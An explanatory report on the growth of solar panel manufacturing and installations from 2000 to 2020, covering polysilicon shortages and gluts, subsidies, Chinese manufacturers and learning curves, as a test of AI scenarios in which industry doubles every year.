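# The growth of solar panel manufacturing since 2000 as a test of AI scenarios that double industry every year

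## The question, the units and the growth record in outline

Solar photovoltaic (PV) devices turn sunlight directly into electricity. The world installed about 0.2 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) of them in 2000 and about 700 GW in 2025, the fastest sustained expansion of an energy technology on record. Several scenarios of what might follow superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, assume an industrial economy that doubles in size about once a year. Such an economy would need an energy supply that grows about as fast. Nobody has seen an economy do this, but people have been building solar panels, and the factories for them, at high speed for a quarter of a century. Their records make solar the best-documented case of fast growth in energy hardware. How fast did solar manufacturing grow, what set the pace, and could anything make it double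 every year?

### From quartz to power plant

Crystalline silicon accounts for more than 98 percent of solar cell production, according to *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (Masson, de l’Epine and colleagues, 2025). The raw material is quartz, and the HKUST Li & Fung Supply Chain Institute's *Where the Sun Shines* traces the chain from the quartz mine to the finished panel. Smelters heat the quartz with carbon in electric furnaces to remove the oxygen, leaving metallurgical silicon. This is still too impure for a solar cell, so chemical plants turn it into a gas, distil the gas and deposit the silicon as polysilicon, a highly purified form that the trade measures in tonnes. Crystal growers melt the polysilicon and draw out a single large crystal, called an ingot. Saws cut the ingot into thin slices called wafers.

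Cell makers treat each wafer so that light knocks electrons loose inside it, and add metal contacts to collect the current. A standard cell today is a rectangle about 18 centimetres wide. Module makers then wire cells together and seal them behind glass to make a module, or panel. Modules in 2024 were usually rated between 440 and 720 watts, so 700 GW is roughly one to one and a half billion modules. Installers fix the modules to a frame or a roof and wire them to an inverter, which converts the current into a form the grid can use.

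Each stage has its own factories, and the stage with the least capacity limits the output of the whole chain. For example, even a modern module plant can't run without wafers.

### Capacity, production, shipments and installations

Manufacturing capacity is what factories could make in a year if they ran at full output. Production is what they actually made, and utilisation is production divided by capacity. Shipments are the modules that left the factory. Annual installations are the panels that went into service during the year. People quote capacity, production, shipments and installations in GW a year and often call any of them "solar growth", although they can differ by hundreds of gigawatts.

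Some of the gap is due to delay. IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), from a research programme under the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that at the end of the year some imported modules are still in warehouses and some finished plants still await commissioning. Other modules never count as new installations because plant owners use them to replace old or faulty ones. Others go onto roofs that official statistics miss. Pakistan is the extreme case. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026), from the European industry association, puts Pakistan's module imports over five years at more than 50 GW, but the country's official scheme for selling rooftop power to the grid registered only 3.7 GW in 2025. IEA PVPS estimates that Pakistanis installed about 16 GW that year.

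The gap between capacity and the other measures is larger and has a different cause. Investors can build more factories than the market needs, as they had by 2024. IEA PVPS estimates that the world would have to install about 1 terawatt (TW, 1,000 GW) a year to use the existing factories. This gap matters for the AI scenarios because capacity is evidence of how fast people can build factories, while installations are evidence of how fast buyers and grids can take the product.

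### Rated power and delivered energy

A panel's rating is its direct-current (DC) output under standard full sunlight. Grids run on alternating current (AC), and an inverter converts DC to AC. Developers of large plants usually choose an inverter with a lower rating than the panels' combined rating, because panels are cheap and grid connections are often scarce. According to IEA PVPS, the panels in most recent large plants are rated at 1.1 to 1.5 times the inverter's power. In some plants with batteries, the ratio exceeds 1.7. One Indian project has 600 megawatts (MW) of panels and 350 MW of AC output, and national statistics can record its capacity as either figure.

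At today's volumes, the choice between AC and DC units noticeably changes the world total. China's energy administration publishes AC figures, and the uncertainty in converting them to DC amounts to 65 GW for 2025 alone, about as much as the European Union installed that year.

Neither rating is what a plant delivers over a year, because of night, cloud and low sun. The capacity factor is average output divided by rated output. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running flat out would generate 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). IEA PVPS estimates that the 2,974 GW in service at the end of 2025 could generate 3,378 TWh a year, which gives

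3,378 TWh ÷ (2.974 TW × 8,760 h) ≈ 0.13.

One GW of panels therefore yields about 1.1 TWh a year, as much as a 130 MW power station running continuously. The panels from 2025 add roughly 790 TWh a year, or 2.6 percent of world electricity demand. IEA PVPS says its estimate is somewhat optimistic because it assumes near-ideal siting and ignores curtailment, which means switching plants off when the grid cannot take their output. SolarPower Europe puts actual generation in 2025 at 2,778 TWh. This implies a capacity factor a little above 12 percent, based on the average of the fleet's capacity at the start and end of that year, so the IEA PVPS estimate is only mildly optimistic.

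A solar plant's capacity factor depends on whether its average output is divided by the DC rating of its panels or the AC rating of its inverter. If the panels' rating is 1.3 times the inverter's, a capacity factor of 13 percent on the DC rating becomes 17 percent on the AC rating. Multiplying AC gigawatts by a DC capacity factor therefore understates the energy produced.

### Doubling time

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year stands at (1 + g)^T times its starting value after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

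T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), with ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

At 20 percent annual growth, the doubling time T is 0.693 / 0.182 = 3.8 years. At 30 percent it is 0.693 / 0.262 = 2.6 years, and at 40 percent it is 0.693 / 0.336 = 2.1 years. At 100 percent it is exactly one year.

Over a decade, doubling every year produces far more growth than doubling every two years, which is about 40 percent a year. Ten years of growth at 20 percent multiplies a quantity by 6.2, at 30 percent by 14, at 40 percent by 29, and at 100 percent by 1,024. From 698 GW in 2025, growth of 40 percent a year would bring yearly installations to about 20 TW in 2035, while a yearly doubling would bring them to about 715 TW, 35 times as much.

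### Stock and flow

Installed capacity is the stock of panels in service at a given date, and annual installations are the flow into that stock. Doubling the flow in 2026 would have meant installing about 1,400 GW, while doubling the stock would have meant installing 2,974 GW, a little over four times the amount installed in 2025. A scenario in which the energy supply doubles every year is a claim about the stock.

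If the flow keeps doubling every year, the stock eventually does too, but with a lag. With installations doubling every year from 2026 on, installed capacity would grow by 47 percent in the first year, 64 percent in the second, 78 percent in the third and 88 percent in the fourth. The stock also responds slowly when the flow falls. SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall by 8 percent in 2026, to 612 GW, but the stock would still grow by about a fifth.

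Even specialists confuse growth in annual installations with growth in total installed capacity. TaiyangNews' *IRENA: Global Solar PV Additions Exceeded 510 GW In 2025* puts the growth in solar installations that year at 27.2 percent, but its own figures, 452 GW and then 510 GW, imply growth of 13 percent. The 27.2 percent is almost certainly the growth in total installed capacity. SolarPower Europe says in one passage of its outlook that annual capacity rose 30 percent in 2025, while the rest of the outlook has annual installations up 12 percent and total installed capacity up 30 percent.

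A cumulative total can also overstate capacity in operation, because many countries add up past installations without subtracting the panels that owners have removed. The error is small so far, since only a little over 300 GW of the world's panels are more than ten years old, and IEA PVPS expects owners to re-equip old sites more often than they abandon them.

### The record from 2000 to 2025

The figures below for 2010 onwards come from a single IEA PVPS series. Those for 2000 and 2005 come from *Installed photovoltaic capacity worldwide*, an online compilation of the same programme's older statistics. Installations in each of those two years are the year-end total minus the previous year-end total. The two series overlap in 2010 and agree to within about 3 percent that year.

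| Year | Annual installations (GW) | Average yearly growth since the row above | Installed capacity at year end (GW) | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.2 | – | 0.5 | – |
| 2005 | 1.4 | 47% | 4.1 | 50% |
| 2010 | 17 | 65% | 41 | 59% |
| 2015 | 51 | 25% | 231 | 41% |
| 2020 | 146 | 23% | 780 | 28% |
| 2022 | 242 | 29% | 1,202 | 24% |
| 2023 | 465 | 92% | 1,674 | 39% |
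| 2024 | 602 | 29% | 2,276 | 36% |
| 2025 | 698 | 16% | 2,974 | 31% |

From 2000 to 2025, annual installations grew by an average of 38 percent a year, doubling every 2.1 years. Installed capacity grew by 41 percent a year, doubling every 2.0 years. If annual installations had doubled every year from 2000, they would have reached the 2025 level by 2012.

Growth varied widely around the average. Installations grew by 55 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, 24 percent a year from 2010 to 2020, and 37 percent a year from 2020 to 2025. Most of that last acceleration happened in 2023. At the 2025 growth rate of 16 percent, installations would take 4.7 years to double.

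In the compiled statistics, annual solar installations more than doubled in 2004, 2008 and 2010, each time from a base below 10 GW, and nearly doubled in 2023 from a base of 242 GW. They never doubled two years running. Installed capacity has not doubled within any calendar year since 2000; its fastest growth was 82 percent, in 2008. Electricity generation, which is what an economy uses, has grown even more slowly in recent years. SolarPower Europe, using data from the think tank Ember, reports that solar generation rose from 853 TWh in 2020 to 2,778 TWh in 2025, a doubling time of 2.9 years.

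The figures in the first row of the table may be too low. According to the compilation's text, installed capacity passed 1 GW in 2000 or earlier, but its table gives only 0.54 GW for the end of that year, probably because it covers only the countries that reported to the programme. Even a large error in the first row would change the average growth rates by only a few percentage points, because they cover 25 years. Starting from 1 GW would lower the average growth of installed capacity from 41 to 38 percent a year. If true installations in 2000 were twice the figure in the table, the average growth of annual installations would fall from 38 to 35 percent.

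### How far the trackers disagree

Estimates of the solar capacity installed in 2025 differ widely, with the highest 37 percent above the lowest. IEA PVPS gives 698 GW, of which it classes 535 GW as confirmed, 73 GW as estimated and 90 GW as expert guesswork. SolarPower Europe, which counts only grid-connected panels, gives 664 GW. The IEA's own figure is a little over 600 GW, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) gives 510 GW.

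Much of the difference between published figures comes from definitions. IRENA's figures represent the maximum net generating capacity of plants, mostly those connected at the end of the calendar year, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Total solar capacity* (2025). That is closer to an AC rating than to the combined rating of the panels. The IEA's figure for 2024 is 553 GW, according to PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*, just below the IEA PVPS range of 554 to 602 GW. IEA PVPS also gives two figures for 2023, 465 GW in its chart and 471 GW in its text, which is why its main report puts growth in 2024 at 28 percent and its fact sheet, IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026), puts it at about 30 percent.

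The trackers agree much more closely on growth, because each one keeps the same conventions from year to year. Installations grew in 2025 by 16 percent according to IEA PVPS, about 12 percent according to SolarPower Europe and the IEA, and 13 percent according to IRENA. In the surge of 2023, IEA PVPS recorded growth of 93 percent and SolarPower Europe 85 percent. The trackers also give similar ratios of installed capacity to annual installations. IEA PVPS put installed capacity at the end of 2025 at 2,974 GW, SolarPower Europe at 2.9 TW and the IEA at about 2.8 TW; IRENA's additions and growth rate together imply about 2.4 TW. On each count, doubling installed capacity within a year would take between four and five times the panels that the same tracker recorded for 2025.

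## 2000 to 2012: subsidised demand, the first polysilicon shortage and the first glut

From 2000 to 2012, annual installations grew by an average of 52 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. They have not grown that fast over any twelve-year period since. Solar power cost several times as much as power from coal or gas at the time, so nearly all of this growth depended on government subsidies to cover the difference.

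### How Japan and Germany made a market

MacroPolo, an archive of research on the Chinese economy, traces the industry's spread beyond the United States to the 1973 oil shock, which impressed Japan and Germany in particular. In 1994 the Japanese government began to pay households about half the cost of a rooftop system. It lowered the subsidy as panels became cheaper and ended it in 2005. Masson and colleagues put Japanese installations at 7 MW in 1994 and 122 MW in 2000, when they made up more than 60 percent of the world total. Installations peaked at 290 MW in 2005 and fell to 210 MW by 2007.

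Germany subsidised solar power with a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for each unit of solar electricity. Under a law of April 2000, grid operators had to buy the output of new solar plants for 20 years, at first for about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, and they passed the cost on to all electricity customers. Homeowners could work out their return before buying panels, and banks could lend against it. From January 2004 parliament raised the rate for small rooftop systems to about 57 cents and lifted a cap on the capacity that could qualify. Plants built in later years got a rate about 5 percent lower for each year of delay. German installations rose from 44 MW in 2000 to 139 MW in 2003 and 670 MW in 2004.

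A feed-in tariff sets the price paid for solar electricity but doesn't limit how much capacity is built. If panels get cheaper faster than the tariff falls, returns rise and developers rush to build until the government cuts the rate. Developers in Spain installed 592 MW in 2007, 3,279 MW in 2008 and, after the government capped the scheme, 49 MW in 2009. Italy installed 2.3 GW in 2010, 9.5 GW in 2011 and 3.7 GW in 2012. Europe accounted for more than 80 percent of the world market from 2008 to 2010, so a decision by one or two governments could change the total installed worldwide.

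The table uses the series from Masson and colleagues.

| Year | Annual installations (GW) | Growth | Module production (GW) | Module manufacturing capacity (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.20 | – | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 2001 | 0.22 | 12% | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 2002 | 0.37 | 67% | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 2003 | 0.43 | 18% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 2004 | 1.14 | 164% | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| 2005 | 1.43 | 25% | 1.53 | 2.5 |
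| 2006 | 1.46 | 2% | 2.07 | 2.9 |
| 2007 | 2.49 | 71% | 3.98 | 7.7 |
| 2008 | 6.92 | 178% | 7.05 | 12.7 |
| 2009 | 8.26 | 19% | 11.3 | 20.3 |
| 2010 | 17.3 | 109% | 21.4 | 34.8 |
| 2011 | 31.7 | 83% | 36.6 | 52.0 |
| 2012 | 30.0 | −5% | 36.5 | 58.0 |

The growth figure for 2004 is somewhat too high because the series omits American installations before that year. IEA PVPS's *Trends 2013 in Photovoltaic Applications* (2013) includes them for both 2003 and 2004, and its totals imply growth of 126 percent. The factory figures include China only from 2006 and countries outside the IEA programme only from 2007, so part of the jump in 2007 comes from wider coverage.

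### A raw material made for computer chips

In 1998 solar manufacturers used about 2,300 tonnes of silicon, according to the trade magazine Sun & Wind Energy (2005). Nearly all of it was off-specification material from the semiconductor industry. In 2004 solar manufacturers used 10,600 tonnes, but the semiconductor industry still supplied only 2,600 tonnes of this material. The rest was polysilicon made for solar cells, almost all of it from Hemlock and Solar Grade Silicon in the United States, Wacker in Germany and Tokuyama in Japan. All of these producers except Solar Grade Silicon sold most of their output to the chip industry.

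A 1999 study for the European Commission predicted a shortage of silicon around 2005, and Hermann Scheer, a German member of parliament, repeated the warning at a solar conference in May 2000. But the chip industry went into a slump, and the polysilicon producers were glad to sell some of their idle capacity to solar firms. With silicon cheap and plentiful, solar manufacturers saw little reason to sign long-term contracts. As late as April 2004, a manager at Wacker complained that hardly any of them would do so.

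In Silicon Valley Watcher's *Polysilicon shortage squeezing solar semi industries*, an industry observer recalls that during the slump, chip companies got all their polysilicon suppliers on the phone at once and made them bid the price down. After that, few producers were eager to spend $200 million on a new plant.

Wacker's marketing director dated the surge in solar orders to November 2003, when Germany's higher tariff was going through parliament. By then the chip industry was recovering. It grew by 28 percent in 2004 and needed about 20,000 tonnes of polysilicon in 2005, so polysilicon producers had little left for solar.

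### The Siemens process and its construction times

Metallurgical silicon contains 0.5 to 1.5 percent of other elements, such as iron, aluminium and boron. Microchips need silicon with no more than about one foreign atom per billion, and solar cells need silicon that is only somewhat less pure. To purify metallurgical silicon, chemical companies grind it and react it with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane (SiHCl₃), a volatile liquid, which they distil in columns the size of a house.

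They then have to turn the purified liquid back into solid silicon, and the standard method for this is the Siemens process. Operators feed trichlorosilane vapour and hydrogen into a closed reactor, where an electric current keeps thin silicon rods at about 1,100 °C. The gas reacts at the hot surface and deposits silicon on the rods:

SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3 HCl

The rods start about a centimetre thick and finish at 15 to 20 centimetres. Photovoltaics International's *Polysilicon production technologies in a volatile market* gives a growth rate of 1 to 2 millimetres of diameter an hour, so one batch takes three to eight days. Workers then have to open the reactor and take out the rods before starting the next batch. The process also leaves silicon tetrachloride, which an efficient plant converts back into trichlorosilane.

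To raise output, a producer therefore needs more reactors, plus the distillation and recycling equipment to serve them. Existing producers took about 18 months to expand a plant. A new plant could easily take three years to engineer, build and bring up to full output, according to Photovoltaics International, and Silicon Valley Watcher also gives three years. Even experienced companies could have trouble starting up a plant. The Norwegian group REC had problems in 2009 with a new plant in Washington state that used a different type of reactor, though by early 2012 it was running more than 40 percent above its design capacity.

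At 40 percent annual growth, demand multiplies by 2.7 in three years. If demand doubled every year, it would multiply by eight in that time, and investors would have to finance plants for that much larger market. Polysilicon producers were far more cautious in 2005, when they planned to add 2,700 tonnes for solar in 2006 and 2,100 tonnes in 2007. The industry expected supply to stay flat in 2005, so these additions would have raised solar's silicon supply by only 13 percent a year from 2004 to 2007.

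Several companies hoped to avoid the Siemens process. Sun & Wind Energy described projects in Norway, France, Japan, Germany and the United States, many due to reach commercial production in 2007 or 2008. Some aimed to purify metallurgical silicon directly, without turning it into a gas. But even with prices at record levels, the industry mostly built more Siemens plants. In 2011 the Siemens process still accounted for 88 percent of polysilicon production, and directly purified metallurgical silicon for 2 percent.

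### Spot prices and contract prices

The spot price of polysilicon, meaning the price for immediate delivery, was about $24 a kilogram in 2003 and up to $50 by early 2005. Greentech Media's *Silicon Starvation* later reported spot prices as high as $300, and DigiTimes put them at $450 to $470 in March 2008. They peaked that year at about $500, about twenty times the 2003 price.

Contract prices rose much less. Lux Research's *Solar State of the Market Q3 2008* (2008) put long-term contracts at just under $80 a kilogram and the spot price above $400. The average price in May 2008 was about $70, according to figures from the magazine *Photon* in the University of Kiel's *The Great Si Crisis in 2007*. With the average so close to the contract price, only a small share of the silicon can have been sold at spot prices. Few manufacturers could have afforded to rely on spot silicon. At 10 grams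 per watt, silicon at $450 a kilogram adds $4.50 to the cost of each watt, more than finished modules sold for per watt.

Solar firms now signed the long contracts they had once refused, and some paid for new plants in advance. Sun & Wind Energy (2006) reported that the American cell maker SunPower had agreed a ten-year supply deal with Hemlock and Wacker and made prepayments to help DC Chemical, a South Korean newcomer, set up its first polysilicon plant. By 2012 DC Chemical, renamed OCI, could make 42,000 tonnes a year, four times what the entire solar industry had used in 2004.

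### How far silicon held back the rest of the chain

Greentech Media wrote at the time that the polysilicon shortage was keeping the industry's growth far below demand. In 2007 manufacturers had to leave about a quarter of their cell and module capacity idle because they lacked silicon. Entrepreneurs could set up a cell line in about a year, but they couldn't get wafers for it until someone had built another polysilicon plant. Polysilicon plants took longer to build than any others in the supply chain, so they set the growth rate of the whole industry.

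The installation figures mostly fit this account. Installations rose by only 2 percent in 2006, and in Germany they fell by 11 percent even though the tariff was still generous. Japan also installed slightly less than the year before, but its subsidy had just ended, so the silicon shortage was not the only cause of the slowdown.

Module production still grew by about a third in both 2005 and 2006. The head of Deutsche Solar, a large German wafer maker, had expected only 10 percent market growth in 2005. Growth exceeded that forecast partly because manufacturers learned to use less silicon. During 2004, Deutsche Solar cut the thickness of most of its wafers from 330 to 270 micrometres, which reduced its silicon use to 12 grams per watt. Figures from IEA PVPS for 2012 imply about 6 grams per watt across the industry.

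The shortage was also temporary. World polysilicon production, for chips and solar cells together, rose from about 28,000 tonnes in 2005 to roughly 240,000 tonnes in 2012. That is growth of 36 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years, even though plants took three years to build. Producers grew this fast by building many plants at once, after high prices and customers' prepayments had made the investment look safe. The long construction time delayed the increase in supply by several years but didn't prevent fast growth afterwards.

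### The entry of Chinese manufacturers

In 2000 Chinese firms made only about 1 percent of the world's solar cells, and their share of modules was probably similarly small. According to ITIF (2020), an American technology-policy think tank, their share of cell production rose from 14 percent in 2006 to 60 percent in 2013. *Climate Technology and Development Case* (Gallagher, 2018) reports that their share of module production had reached 60 percent by 2011, and IEA PVPS puts it above 60 percent in 2012. These firms had few customers at home. In 2011 Chinese factories made more than 20 GW of modules, while China installed only 2 to 3 GW.

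Suntech, the best known of these firms, is an example of how the earliest ones started. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained as a solar researcher at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, founded it in Wuxi in 2001 with money from firms linked to the city government. Suntech opened its first cell line, with a capacity of 10 MW a year, in 2002. *Revisiting the history books*, an account of the company's Australian roots, says that most of the equipment was second-hand. Ted Szpitalak, who had worked in the university's solar laboratories since the 1980s, bought the machines and got them running. A week after Suntech's line opened, SolarWorld opened its first line in Europe, a ready-made 30 MW plant on which it reported spending €40 million.

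Suntech and its Chinese rivals soon moved on to new machinery, spending some $30 billion on equipment from Europe, the United States and Japan. Much of the know-how came with the machines, so newcomers could buy it. Low wages gave the Chinese companies a cost advantage in the early years, before automation made labour less important, and wary German buyers tried their panels because they had international certification. Scientific American's *Why China Is Dominating the Solar Industry* describes Chinese companies hiring foreign specialists and looking worldwide for machinery and polysilicon as demand spread from Germany to Spain and Italy. American industry veterans told the magazine that firms moving to China also received tax credits.

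Much of the early money came from foreign investors. Suntech listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2005 and raised $455 million, twice its sales for that year, according to ChinaFile's *The Sun Kings*. Trina, Yingli, JA Solar and the wafer maker LDK all listed in the United States within the next two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, state banks became the main source of new money. In 2010 the China Development Bank offered Suntech credit of about $7.3 billion and LDK about $8.9 billion, though such firms drew only part of the credit offered.

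With money and equipment available, the world's module capacity grew from 7.7 GW a year in 2007 to 52 GW in 2011. That is 61 percent a year, or a doubling every year and a half.

### Four years of near-doubling

Installations grew even faster, multiplying by 12.7 between 2007 and 2011, an average of 89 percent a year. Doubling every year would have multiplied them by 16. No other four-year period since 2000 came as close, so this period is the best precedent in the solar record for an industry that doubles every year.

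The circumstances were unusually favourable. The industry started with many idle factories, because manufacturers had built cell and module lines faster than they could get silicon for them. Module factories ran at 52 percent of capacity in 2007 and 70 percent in 2011, so part of the growth in output came from existing plants. European feed-in tariffs placed almost no limit on how much solar power customers had to pay for. This was affordable at first because growth started from only 2.5 GW a year. By 2011, however, the world market was worth about $110 billion, according to IEA PVPS, and governments were cutting their tariffs. Installations fell the following year.

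### The first glut

Polysilicon prices collapsed twice. The first fall began in late 2008, when the financial crisis cut off credit for solar projects and the Spanish market closed, just as new polysilicon plants were starting up. The spot price fell to $125 a kilogram by March 2009 and $55 by April 2010, according to Sun & Wind Energy (2012). Demand from Germany and Italy then lifted it to $78 in April 2011. In the second fall, it dropped to $28 by April 2012 and to between $15 and $21 in December 2012.

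By 2012 every stage of the supply chain had too much capacity. Polysilicon plants could make more than 380,000 tonnes a year, almost twice what solar cells required. Chinese wafer factories could make 50 GW a year but made 28 GW. Module factories worldwide could make 58 GW and made 36.5 GW, while customers installed 30 GW. Part of the gap between production and installations was unsold stock, and part was probably the usual undercount of installations.

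Module factories ran at 63 percent of capacity in 2012, more than during the silicon shortage of 2007, so they were not unusually idle for the time. Low utilisation can mean that factories lack either customers or an input. The price of polysilicon can be used to tell which, since it was $450 a kilogram when polysilicon was scarce and $20 when it was plentiful. Module prices also fell, from roughly $4 a watt in 2008 to less than $1 in 2012. Some of that decline came from a lasting fall in costs, and some from lower profits for manufacturers.

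Some of the surplus capacity was too expensive to use. China could make 190,000 tonnes of polysilicon in 2012 but made only 71,000 and imported 82,700, 28 percent more than in 2011. Photovoltaics International attributes this to the high costs of small Chinese plants. Of the 43 Chinese producers in 2011, 19 had a capacity of 1,500 tonnes or less. Plants of this kind did not recycle their silicon tetrachloride, used more than 300 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram and had costs of up to $70 a kilogram. Their owners had built them to sell at shortage prices, and when polysilicon sold for $20 a kilogram, importing it was cheaper.

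Long construction times help to explain the glut as well as the shortage. An investor who ordered a plant when polysilicon cost $400 would open it two or three years later, along with other investors who had responded to the same price. EnergyTrend reports that LDK opened two polysilicon plants in 2009, after the price had crashed, and that such plants can cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Demand also responds slowly, and IEA PVPS estimates that lower prices take one to two years to open up new solar markets. It also notes that many manufacturers kept expanding in 2012 despite warnings that the market might stagnate.

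Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis* finds the same pattern much earlier. From 1981 to 2004, the contract price regularly took seven to eight years to move from peak to trough or from trough to peak. After that, the interval halved to four years. In 2012, both Bernreuter and an executive at the equipment maker GT Advanced Technologies extrapolated from the shorter cycle and expected the next shortage in 2016, but the second major shortage did not come until 2021.

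### Bankruptcies and trade duties

The Californian company Solyndra filed for bankruptcy in September 2011. It made tube-shaped thin-film panels without polysilicon, which was an advantage until silicon became cheap. It had also borrowed heavily under a $535 million federal loan guarantee. Q-Cells of Germany, once the world's largest cell maker, filed for insolvency in April 2012.

Suntech and LDK lasted longer, probably because state banks and local governments were reluctant to let them fail. Suntech defaulted on $541 million of bonds in March 2013, and its main subsidiary entered insolvency proceedings in Wuxi within days. LDK missed a bond payment the next month. In February 2014 it went into provisional liquidation in the Cayman Islands, where it was incorporated.

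These failures wiped out shareholders but closed fewer factories than one might expect. The Korean group Hanwha bought Q-Cells and kept it in business, and a Chinese competitor took over Suntech's main operations. Smaller manufacturers closed plants, mainly in Europe and the United States, but the world's module capacity still rose to 60 GW in 2013.

Western manufacturers also asked their governments for protection. In late 2012 the United States imposed anti-dumping duties of 18 to 250 percent on Chinese cells and on modules containing them, plus anti-subsidy duties of about 15 percent. Chinese module makers responded by buying cells from Taiwan, where cell production rose by a quarter in 2012. The European Union introduced a provisional duty of 11.8 percent in June 2013 and planned to raise it to an average of 47.6 percent in August. Before the increase took effect, most Chinese exporters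 accepted a minimum price and a limit on volume instead. China imposed provisional duties on American and South Korean polysilicon.

These duties did not create new demand for the surplus panels. Europe's share of world installations fell from 82 percent in 2010 to 59 percent in 2012, and its biggest markets were shrinking. China introduced a national feed-in tariff in 2011, but in 2012 its home market still absorbed only about a seventh of the modules its factories made.

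## 2013 to 2020: falling costs, factory investment and failed forecasts

After the glut of 2012, manufacturers had spare capacity and panels were cheap. Annual installations rose from 30 GW in 2012 to 146 GW in 2020, or 22 percent a year. At that rate they doubled every three and a half years, about half the pace of the previous twelve years.

### Installations year by year

As European governments cut their subsidies, China and Japan became the main markets. Japan had introduced a generous feed-in tariff in July 2012, and China installed more than any other country in every year shown below. The totals from 2014 on come from Masson and colleagues, and the figures for China are those totals multiplied by the largest market's share. The 2013 total is the difference between two year-end totals and could be off by a gigawatt or two.

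| Year | Annual installations (GW) | Growth | China (GW) | Rest of the world (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 37 | 25% | – | – |
| 2014 | 40 | 8% | 10 | 30 |
| 2015 | 51 | 26% | 15 | 36 |
| 2016 | 77 | 51% | 34 | 42 |
| 2017 | 103 | 35% | 53 | 51 |
| 2018 | 109 | 6% | 45 | 64 |
| 2019 | 114 | 4% | 31 | 83 |
| 2020 | 146 | 29% | 48 | 98 |

China paid for its feed-in tariff with a surcharge on electricity bills, and by 2018 the surcharge fund was more than 100 billion yuan short. On 31 May 2018 the planning commission, the finance ministry and the energy administration issued a joint notice with immediate effect. They stopped approving new subsidised large plants, limited subsidised small systems to 10 GW for the year, and lowered the tariffs by 0.05 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Chinese installations fell by about 15 percent in 2018 and by almost a third in 2019.

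World installations still grew slightly, because the rest of the world installed 27 percent more in 2018 and 29 percent more in 2019. Module prices dropped after the notice, which helped buyers elsewhere. Growth outside China was between 18 and 29 percent every year from 2015 to 2020. China's subsidy policy caused most of the surge of 2016 and 2017 and most of the stall that followed, much as Spain and Italy had moved the world total a decade earlier.

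### The learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from his work on aeroplanes, that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This is Wright's law, and its graph is the learning curve. If X is everything made so far and C₀ is the unit cost when that total stood at X₀, then

C(X) = C₀ (X / X₀)^(−b).

Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the fraction saved per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20 percent corresponds to b = 0.32.

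The world had about 103 GW of solar panels at the end of 2012 and 780 GW at the end of 2020. Few panels had worn out, so these figures are close to cumulative production. The increase is log₂(780/103) = 2.9 doublings. At a 20 percent learning rate, a module that cost $1 per watt in 2012 would have cost 0.8^2.9 = 52 cents per watt in 2020. Modules actually sold for 20 to 25 cents per watt by then, which implies a learning rate of well over 30 percent for those eight years.

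Published estimates differ in much the same way. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (2016) fits the long record of module prices and finds a learning rate of 20.1 percent, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. *A key feedback loop* (2024), a study of the materials needed for electricity infrastructure, uses 20 percent. *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* (2024) gives 25 percent for silicon modules over the past 40 years and 32 percent for 2006 to 2020.

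The choice of years explains much of the spread. A series starting in 2006 begins during the polysilicon shortage, when modules were unusually expensive, and one ending in 2020 includes the price falls that followed the glut and China's subsidy cut. The 2016 study shows the same disturbance, with prices levelling off and then dropping below the fitted curve. The study's small error margin reflects only how well a single line fits past prices, so the slope could still change afterwards.

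In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) track the cost of solar electricity, which depends on inverters, labour and interest rates as well as panels. They find that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by 44 percent a year for 30 years, while its cost fell by roughly 10 percent a year. Together these trends imply b = ln(1/0.9) / ln(1.44) = 0.29, a learning rate of 18 percent.

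These differences matter in long extrapolations. After ten doublings, cost falls to 11 percent of its original level at a 20 percent learning rate, 6 percent at 25 percent, and 2 percent at 32 percent. Forecasts that extend the curve to other products, as some AI scenarios do with robots, are just as sensitive to the learning rate but have far less data behind them.

### What made modules cheaper

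Wright's law relates cost to output without explaining the connection. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) models the cost of a module as the sum of spending on silicon, spending on other materials, and expenses that depend on plant size, such as labour, electricity and depreciation. The paper applies this model to data for 1980, 2001 and 2012, when a module cost $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars.

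Several variables changed at once, so the researchers had to divide the savings among them. They took the logarithm of each variable's effect on a cost component and multiplied it by a representative size of that component for the period. The resulting contributions add up exactly to the total fall in cost.

| Share of the fall in module cost | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
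| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per unit of wafer area | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer rejects | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

Module efficiency, the share of sunlight a panel turns into electricity, rose from 8 percent in 1980 to 15.2 percent in 2012. A more efficient module produces more watts from the same glass, silicon and labour, which lowers every part of the cost per watt. Wafers also became thinner, from 500 to 180 micrometres, and sawing wasted less of the ingot.

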